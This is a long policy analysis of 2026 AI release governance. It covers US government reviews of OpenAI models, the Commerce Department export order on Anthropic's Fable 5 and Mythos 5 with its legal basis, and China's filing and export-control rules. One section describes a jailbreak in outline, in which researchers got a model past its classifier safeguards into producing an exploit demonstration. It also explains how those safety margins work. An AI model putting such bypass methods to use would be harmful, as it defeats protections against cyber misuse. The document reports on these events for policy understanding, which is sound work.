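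OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first major test of the finished framework. OpenAI had concluded that the model met the "critical" cybersecurity level in its own safety rules, a rating no earlier OpenAI model had received. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

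The government reviewed Astra before its release on 3 September. Altman confirmed this in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He called the review "productive" and voluntary, and added, "But we of course did it." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had gone through its "standard testing process" with the government. When Fortune (2026) asked about the process, he would not describe it and said it had nuances that would be easy to misstate.

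OpenAI released Astra first to organisations in the Daybreak programme and planned to give paying ChatGPT customers and software developers access within days. The public version refuses to write even a simple demonstration of an exploit, and OpenAI reserved the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers that included the US government. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

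In June OpenAI blamed the government for the limited launch of GPT-5.6, but it presented the restrictions on Astra as its own, based on its safety rules and using its access programme, Daybreak. CNBC's report in July had left Daybreak's future in doubt, but the programme survived, at least in name. Officials may have privately approved the list of first users, but the public evidence for government control is weaker for Astra than for GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI rated Astra the more dangerous model.

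OpenAI also pulled the planned release of GPT-6.1 at the end of September. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, treats this as the company's decision. There seems to be no comparable public account of a government review for models released from October to December. Reviews may still have continued, because the government does not publish their results and outsiders usually hear about a review only if the company mentions it.

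The administration told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Trump's order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case that the United States now licenses frontier models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he concedes that no single step created such a system but argues that the steps together did. On 2 June, Trump said he was not requiring a licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls that took Anthropic's models away from the public. Two weeks after that, OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and the government then cleared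 it for general release. Conner concludes that the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer.

The argument also has support from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. Its paper *What Should Be Done*, published on 26 June 2026, says the voluntary programme has proved to be an involuntary licensing system, as the paper's author predicted when Trump signed the order. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, prefers the term "soft compliance", and told Yicai that once the White House decides a model is a security risk, its developer cannot refuse.

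Licensing normally means that anyone who acts without permission faces a penalty. No law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so the argument depends on whether companies reasonably expect to suffer for refusing a request. Conner has good grounds for thinking they do. The government had just shown that it could take a model off the market within days of its launch, and OpenAI gave up a launch it had planned and publicly said it wanted.

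However, the sequence of events is weaker evidence than it looks. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI therefore began cooperating before the threat that supposedly made it cooperate, although it agreed to restrict the launch afterwards. Companies also have other reasons to accept a short delay. They sell to the government, want its information about hackers, and would look reckless if they ignored a warning and something went wrong.

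The best test of the White House official's denial would be a company refusing a review and releasing its model anyway. If the company faced no consequences, the denial would be much more credible. Altman's "of course" could mean either that OpenAI thought the review worthwhile or that it saw no realistic alternative, and readers can't tell which from a polite interview.

Conner's description fits GPT-5.6 fairly well. The government asked for a restriction, the company complied against its stated wishes, and the restriction ended when officials agreed. But a licensing system would need to work this way for covered models generally. The evidence for Astra shows only that the government reviewed it. Google also gave officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, but this early access does not show that Google needed their permission.

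The arrangement is also less orderly than the comparison with licensing implies. Under Trump's order, a developer of a covered model cannot read the criteria, get a decision by a known date or appeal a refusal, all of which an applicant for an ordinary licence can usually do.

### Secrecy and the advantage of large companies

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what standards it used to evaluate models. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups later called for the framework to be published.

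The government has good reason to keep its test tasks secret, because developers could otherwise train models for them, but this doesn't justify hiding most of the rest of the process. An attacker would learn very little from the rules on how officials store a company's data or how an organisation becomes a trusted partner.

Secrecy may also help the largest companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the companies that have read the framework are mostly large, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were able to comment on the draft and can now plan their releases around it. A start-up about to produce its first covered model may have to guess what the framework says.

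The burden of review currently falls on the leading companies. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that government control of releases was "hugely bearish" for investors, because delays to the companies' most valuable products could lower their valuations. In the same article, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, other investors and executives said they would accept regulation but wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Large companies can probably absorb a two-week delay. The trusted partners may gain the more lasting advantage, because they can use a better model before their competitors, whether or not they are working on security.

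### Favouritism, retaliation and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Nobody outside the process knows the criteria for choosing partners, so nobody can check whether officials apply them fairly. Conner imagines an administration that makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or that delays one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. He does not claim that either has happened, but the scenarios are still reasonable grounds for objecting to the design, since the order contains nothing that would prevent or expose such a decision.

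More evidence supports the fear of retaliation. According to Conner, the Pentagon has been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February 2026, after the company tried to negotiate the terms of a contract for AI services on classified systems. The government moved against Anthropic the day before OpenAI signed its own contract for such services. The administration has since defended in federal court its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, a label for companies considered a danger to their customers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra.

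The dispute matters for section 3 because the Pentagon is one of the three departments in charge of the procedure, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, decides which models are covered. Anthropic therefore has to submit its models to a department it is fighting in court. By May, the NSA had used Mythos to look for flaws in the government's Microsoft software, while other agencies could not use Anthropic's products. This suggests that the ban had more to do with the contract than with security, since a company too risky for most of the government would probably also be too risky for one of its most secretive agencies.

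Some officials and advisers also blame Anthropic for the need for scrutiny. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, complained to reporters that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon".

None of this proves that officials used the review to punish Anthropic. They also restricted OpenAI, nine days after Altman talked with Trump at a G7 meeting, so being on good terms with the president did not protect it. They let Anthropic comment on the draft framework and invited it to the August meeting. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But because the government's reasons are secret and its quarrel with Anthropic is public, even a sound security decision about the company will look like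 revenge.

### Speed and consent

Supporters of an informal process can point out that Congress was slow to legislate. Altman told Axios that he had expected Congress to pass a basic framework after he testified in 2023, and that it never did. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, Trump signed his order less than two months later, and officials were reviewing models within weeks. A statute would almost certainly have taken longer, and some of the models would have been released before it passed.

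The government acted quickly but without much preparation. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed because some officials had been dismissive of the risks. He called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. The need for speed is a good defence of what happened in June, when there was no framework, but not of keeping the finished framework secret in October.

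The other reply is that the companies agreed. OpenAI praised the Astra review. When Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model, it promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* to cooperate more closely with the government on testing before release. These statements deserve some weight, because both companies have long said that frontier models need outside testing. But the companies made them while the government could still delay their next product. Their consent also doesn't address the objections of people who were never asked, such as rival developers, customers left off the list and the public.

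Conner wants the government to keep the power to hold back a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to grant that power openly and for limited periods, with public disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the president.

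## The US export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone within hours, and Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later. According to law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

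### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. The public got Fable 5, which had the strongest protections against misuse that Anthropic had ever used, and a small number of Project Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer protections, for defensive work. Anyone who bypassed all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have had access to roughly the same abilities as Mythos 5.

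Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of those safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

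Lutnick's order still allowed Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users and left its older models running. A developer that already checked identities could have kept its American customers, so the same order might do much less damage to another company, or to Anthropic later.

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Everyone else still needed a licence, and the order on Fable 5 did not change. Lutnick kept the right to alter the list at any time.

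He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) slightly understates the duration in its title, since the requirement lasted two and a half weeks. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. On the day the restriction ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have access to the model.

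### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government never published its evidence. The fullest public version of its case comes from Trump's adviser David Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls because Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon". The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that the technique unlocked the model's ability to find zero-days and write working exploits.

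Anthropic described a much smaller problem. Its 12 June statement said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June, after reviewing the Amazon report with the government and Amazon, the company acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it also reported that when it tried the same tasks on weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

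Anthropic also showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she says the order "seems way out of line" with what the researchers found. More than 100 other security researchers objected that the ban was hindering defensive work, according to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

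On the public evidence, Anthropic's description of what the technique produced is more convincing than Sacks's. Anthropic had strong reason to play the problem down and chose which comparisons to publish, but it named the models and the tasks, so Amazon or the government could have contradicted it, whereas Sacks's term "cyber weapon" is too vague to check.

That doesn't completely answer the government's concern. Officials may have cared less about these flaws than about how easily the researchers got to them. If a fairly simple request worked within three days of release, somebody else might soon find one that unlocked much more.

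Anthropic replied that the Amazon researchers had only reached a safety margin built into Fable 5's safeguards. In these safeguards, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, which created a margin around the dangerous ones. A narrow jailbreak might get somebody into that margin, while a universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's account is plausible, but outsiders can't see where the margin ends.

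The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. Sacks said that Anthropic refused to act and "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". An Anthropic source told Axios that after Amodei and colleagues learned the government would impose the controls, they explained to officials why they thought the jailbreak was minor. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic declined to withdraw a model it considered safe. The disagreement matters because the order is easier to defend if Anthropic had already refused a request to act than if the order came without warning.

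Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no company can yet prevent every jailbreak. This would be true if the standard allowed no jailbreaks. Lutnick never said what his standard was, so other developers could not tell whether their models met it.

### What changed before Commerce lifted the order

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

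According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic separately offered designated agencies expanded early access to new models that advance abilities relevant to national security. It would let them test both the models and their safeguards, and would provide staff and significant computing power for the work.

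Anthropic's commitments may have mattered more than the classifier. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the safeguards were already strong when Lutnick acted, and the technical improvement since then was small. He also kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. Commerce therefore used a restriction on two existing models to get commitments about future ones, although Executive Order 14409 had made such cooperation voluntary. Anthropic might have agreed to some of it anyway, since it had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years.

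One useful result was a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It measures how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. Officials might score it differently, but they and Anthropic would at least be using the same criteria.

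### How the export power works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences to export goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter can usually look up a product on a public control list. Lutnick instead used an is-informed letter, a notice that one company now needs a licence for a named item.

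An is-informed letter takes effect immediately, without public comment, and the government doesn't publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, sometimes as a first step towards a public rule. But nobody had used one so broadly before. Outsiders learned the legal grounds for the Anthropic letter when Bloomberg obtained and published it on 16 June.

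Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 Act and lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b). It lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence for a specific export when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that he feared this, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

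Both provisions apply to exports, but nothing leaves the country when a French engineer in San Francisco uses a model on an American server. For people like that engineer, the order depends on the "deemed export" rule in 15 C.F.R. § 734.13, under which a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil has legally exported it to the country that person comes from. US permanent residents are not foreign persons, so the order was slightly narrower than Anthropic's phrase "any foreign national" implies.

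The order is lawful as written only if the models are something Commerce can control, if using them counts as an export or a release, and if the risk from military intelligence justifies a worldwide requirement. Lawyers have doubts about all three conditions.

The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not say which items Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were needed for. The definition mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and was not included with AI in mind.

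The worldwide scope is also hard to reconcile with a regulation about particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but says that requiring a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country, has no precedent. The government could reasonably answer that a ban limited to China would be unenforceable because a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account in Canada, but the same officer could use the account of an American, whose access the order did not restrict.

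Four House members, two from each party, put many of these questions to Lutnick on 18 June in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as § 4817(b)(2)(B) requires before officials identify an emerging technology, and if not, what allowed Lutnick to skip those steps.

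### Whether answering a prompt is an export

A customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is "a considerable stretch" to call such use a release of the model's technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one either, because neither reveals the underlying technology. By that standard, Anthropic would be releasing technology to a foreign engineer who works directly with the weights, but probably not to a foreign customer.

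BIS had also said for years that foreigners' remote use of cloud software is not an export, or a deemed export, if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that together reflect this position. The cloud industry has relied on them widely, and BIS still had all three on its website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June. But under the reasoning in the Anthropic letter, many ordinary cloud services with foreign customers might need licences.

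The regulations' treatment of conventional software also weakens the government's case. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then translate it into object code, which a computer runs. The definition of a deemed export expressly excludes object code, so a company can give a foreign colleague in the United States a working program without making one. A skilled engineer can reconstruct some of the source code from that program, though it takes a lot of work. Harvard Law Review argues that if sharing object code is not a release despite this possibility, sharing a model's answers should not be one just because someone could learn about the model from them.

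The government's best reply is probably that foreign laboratories could use distillation to copy the model. A laboratory that asks Fable 5 millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers may acquire many of Fable 5's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic can hardly dismiss this argument, because it has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models in this way.

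Distillation weakens the comparison with object code, since it can transfer much of what makes a model valuable. But it requires an enormous number of the model's answers. The risk of distillation might justify limits on bulk use, or a ban on accounts that appear to be copying the model, but it is a poor reason to stop a Canadian lawyer from asking a few questions about a contract. It also has little to do with the jailbreak, which was the government's reported reason for acting.

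Rozenshtein suggests that the government could also argue that the controlled technology is the model's answer. If Fable 5 gives a foreign user the information needed to develop or operate a controlled hacking tool, Anthropic has released that information. This avoids the problem that the user never sees the model. It also explains why the old advice on cloud services may fit AI badly. Online accounting software returns a customer's own figures in a new form, whereas a model can produce an exploit that the customer could not have written.

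Lutnick's order covered the two named models rather than particular answers, and it required a licence for any access, even for people who wanted help with a school essay. To justify an order this broad on the basis of the models' answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Rozenshtein recognises this and treats the blanket ban as depending on how well the safeguards work.

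The weights are the easiest part of a model to fit into export law, as Rozenshtein also says. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the API, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the company's foreign staff. It could even block access for researchers Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

Rozenshtein made a fairly modest claim when he called the order's legal authority "plausible", though his article is often the starting point for the view that the order was lawful. He wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and was comparing the order with the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which he considered legally dubious. He also thought it "far from clear" that using a model remotely is an export. His argument gives good support to a control on weights, some to a control on dangerous answers, and much less to what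 Lutnick ordered.

Other legal powers would not have easily solved the problem. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so sanctions law can cover a service that export law may not. But Congress has barred the use of sanctions law against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

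### The January 2025 rule on weights

The Biden administration had tried a more conventional way to control models, the AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce issued in January 2025. It limited how many advanced chips each country could buy and added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the export control list. A company could check whether the rule covered its model, and all its competitors faced the same requirement.

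The control applied to a model's weights, so it would not have stopped foreigners from using the model through an API. Mayer Brown notes that the rule did not address whether a model as a whole counts as technology. Even if the rule had been in force in June 2026, Lutnick would have needed a further argument to restrict Fable 5's customers.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation", and that it would not enforce it in the meantime. Harvard Law Review says BIS rescinded the rule that month, but Mayer Brown was still referring to a policy of non-enforcement more than a year later. Either way, developers do not have to comply with it. The Commerce Department had rejected a general control on weights as too burdensome, but thirteen months later it imposed a much wider control on Anthropic without warning.

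### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving Commerce clearer power over remote use. The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, would add remote access to the activities that the 2018 Act covers. It defines remote access as access to a controlled item "by a foreign person through a network connection", from a location other than the item's, if the commerce secretary decides that using the item could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

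The bill's sponsors mostly had Chinese companies in mind, which cannot buy the best American chips but can rent time on them in overseas data centres. In the House debate on 12 January 2026, printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the lead sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", calling this a major loophole. Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said more cautiously that existing law did "not explicitly cover" it. Another sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, said the bill could also cover remote use of tools designed for offensive cyber operations, a description that comes close to fitting Mythos 5.

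In these speeches, five months before Lutnick's letter, supporters of tighter controls told the House that Commerce lacked the power he went on to use. That is awkward for Lutnick, but it doesn't prove he lacked the power, because Congress sometimes passes bills to confirm a power that an agency may already have, and a court would look mainly at the text of the 2018 Act. Under the bill, the government would still have to show that an AI model is an item Commerce can already control, because the bill applies only to such items.

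The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee. The committee also has a companion bill that Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025. In August 2026, PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed the House bill as in committee.

In November 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discussed a new Commerce rule to restrict China's remote access to advanced computing power. The rule concerns renting chips, not querying a model, and it is much narrower than the Anthropic order because it targets one country. But lawyers can no longer say, as many did in June, that BIS does not regulate remote access.

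### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a litigation software company with some employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in the federal district court in Washington, asking the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026).

Legion mainly argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which Congress has protected from some trade controls. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company said that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the model was integral to its platform. Legion was a useful plaintiff because it could point to a direct loss and was not in a dispute with the Pentagon.

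Legion sued 11 days after the order, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, and no judge answered the question it raised. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

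### A power that courts have not tested

The government showed that it could take a leading AI model off the world market in an evening, with one letter and no new legislation. It published no evidence and held no hearing, and Anthropic complied despite disagreeing. The letter gave the government actual control over access to the model, which Executive Order 14409 alone had not provided. Officials acted because of what the model might help somebody do, and Anthropic said it had not heard of any worrying jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm.

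The order is weaker evidence of a general policy on dangerous capabilities. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, though in Anthropic's tests, several of them could do everything in the Amazon report. The Pentagon's long dispute with Anthropic makes it even harder to know why the government treated the company differently. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

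Lutnick did not claim power over training. Anthropic kept both models, and its American employees could legally keep using them and building new ones. But for two weeks the company could not lawfully let its foreign employees use its best models. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a longer ban could have slowed Anthropic's work on its next model even though Commerce does not license training runs.

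If a court decides that answering a prompt is not a release, Commerce would lose most of its power over a model's customers but could still try to control the weights and the foreign employees who handle them. A ruling may take a long time. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and a customer's case tends to end when the customer regains access to the model, so the government can avoid an unfavourable decision by lifting an order quickly. The Pentagon's measures against Anthropic lasted much longer, and a federal judge had time to rule against them, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported in August. That decision concerned different powers and does not settle whether the export order was lawful.

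Commerce could make its position clearer without waiting for a court or Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS identifies the technical features that concern it, it could publish them in 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list. Companies would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence, though they could still dispute whether BIS has authority over a model that people use remotely.

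## China's registration and export rules for AI models

Chinese officials have been able to hold back a public chatbot since 2023, three years before the US government began asking developers to limit releases. They have used that power mainly to control what chatbots tell people. In 2026 the commerce ministry began work on separate rules, based on export law, that would cover the country's most capable models.

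### Filing before a public launch

The filing system comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. The independent researcher Hogue-Spears explains in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that the measures regulate services rather than models, and apply when a company offers generative AI to the public in China. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must complete a government security assessment and file its algorithm before launch. Regulators collect information on where the training data came from, how the algorithm works and what safety controls the company uses. The company must also follow rules on political content.

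Baidu released its Ernie Bot chatbot 16 days after the measures took effect. By April 2025, companies had filed 346 services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

Whether a service needs an assessment depends more on its audience than on the model's ability. A mediocre chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people needs one, but a model that can break into a bank's network does not if its developer keeps it for research or internal use. Regulators deliberately left out research. Teng (2023) reports that the scope of the rules had narrowed dramatically, to programs available to the public. Jeremy Daum, who runs the blog China Law Translate, wrote that many of the strictest controls now gave way to promoting innovation, which he thought might mean that Beijing saw itself in an AI race.

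Filing is compulsory, unlike the American review, but it doesn't depend on what a model can do, so it isn't capability governance. Hogue-Spears argues that Beijing could easily change this by making companies disclose advanced cyber abilities in the same filing and report when they retrain a model or connect it to new tools. That is probably right legally. But the filing requirement still wouldn't cover models that developers don't offer to the Chinese public, and regulators used to checking political content would need different experts to test for hacking ability.

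The internet regulator has been slow to make this change. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, it has issued few new binding rules and has kept its influence through yearly updates to a safety framework. The September 2025 version lists loss of control as a risk and calls for circuit breakers under human authority, but companies don't have to follow it. A month later, China revised its Cybersecurity Law. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a new article commits the government to better risk monitoring and safety oversight of AI. The commitment is general and does not specify which AI capabilities should concern officials.

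### The Manus sale and the July talks

The commerce ministry was more concerned about losing Chinese technology to foreign buyers. Manus, an AI agent start-up, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. 荣 reports that Chinese ministries intervened within two weeks. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered the parties to undo the sale, and in August Manus said it was independent again. Researchers at Fudan University had criticised the company's move abroad as a "bath", meaning an attempt to wash off its Chinese origins before the sale.

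By then officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the models themselves. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story from 8 July, cites three people familiar with meetings over the previous month. The commerce ministry led the talks, which included Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. The limits under discussion covered the most advanced models, both closed and open, including some that the companies had not yet released. One of the three said officials also talked about restricting who could invest in AI start-ups and treating theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Nothing had been settled, and any limits might apply only to future models.

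Two of the sources said officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests. Keeping Chinese models in China would not help prevent that. The worry better supports building a Chinese equivalent, which Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, has urged.

The strictest public proposal came from a group of Chinese legal experts who met in May to discuss open-source AI. According to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, they suggested a simple filing for basic tools and a security review for more advanced ones. Developers of the most sensitive frontier models would have to withhold them from public release or limit them to domestic use.

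### The October proposal

The commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48 on 16 October, proposing to add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list, along with 17 from biomedicine and solar power. Companies may not export banned technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The table shows the main AI entries.

| Technology | Banned from export | Restricted | Source |
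|---|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data", or models that meet a compute, size or rank condition | 荣 |
| Agents | High-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set levels of planning, teamwork or tool use | 荣 |
| Hacking techniques | AI-driven creation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | 央视新闻 |
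| Chips and clusters | None | Design of advanced chips; techniques for clusters of at least 10,000 accelerators | 荣 |

A model needs to meet only one of the compute, size and rank conditions (10²⁶ FLOP, two trillion parameters or a top-ten place), while the two data categories apply to models of any size. "Core data" is the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, so the ministries presumably fear that foreigners could extract state secrets from a model trained on it. That would be a reason to protect the data even if the model were too weak to help an attacker.

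Besides setting planning and tool-use thresholds for agents, the ministries would restrict technology that lets at least 60 agents work together at a set speed and consistency. Another entry would cover systems that make complex decisions within 200 milliseconds, control at least ten units and beat 90% of people at standard strategy games. 荣 places this entry among military and dual-use controls, but thinks it could also cover the technology behind game-playing systems from Tencent and NetEase. The companies could still sell their games abroad, because the controls don't apply to products made with a listed technology.

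The entries on hacking come closest to American concerns about Mythos. A commerce ministry spokesperson told CCTV News that malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure and would be dangerous if non-state groups obtained it. But the ban covers only exports, so it would not stop a Chinese company or government agency from developing the technology and using it in China.

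### Which routes abroad stay open

The spokesperson said the test was whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A company that lets foreigners use a restricted model through an API, app or website keeps the technology in China, so it would not need a licence. It also would not need one for a lightweight version that runs on a user's own device, though that software does leave the country.

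Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export. The state news agency Xinhua reports in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) that a developer using its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence, which officials grant almost as soon as the company reports the export. A full licence review would therefore mainly affect developers that want to install closed models on foreign customers' machines. Baidu would probably need one to do this with its closed model ERNIE 5.0.

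The rules would be even looser for open models. The ministries would exempt technology that is already public, and 财新网 reports that developers who publish restricted models in future could also get automatic licences. This is much milder than what officials discussed in July or the legal experts suggested in May. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations said the ministries had changed some AI entries after the first draft, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

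The automatic licence is a weak safeguard against dangerous abilities because officials learn that a company is about to publish a model but have little time to test it first. The spokesperson also mentioned no exception for models that are good at finding software flaws. A developer might therefore need a full review to install a closed model for one foreign bank, but be able to release an equally capable open model worldwide almost immediately.

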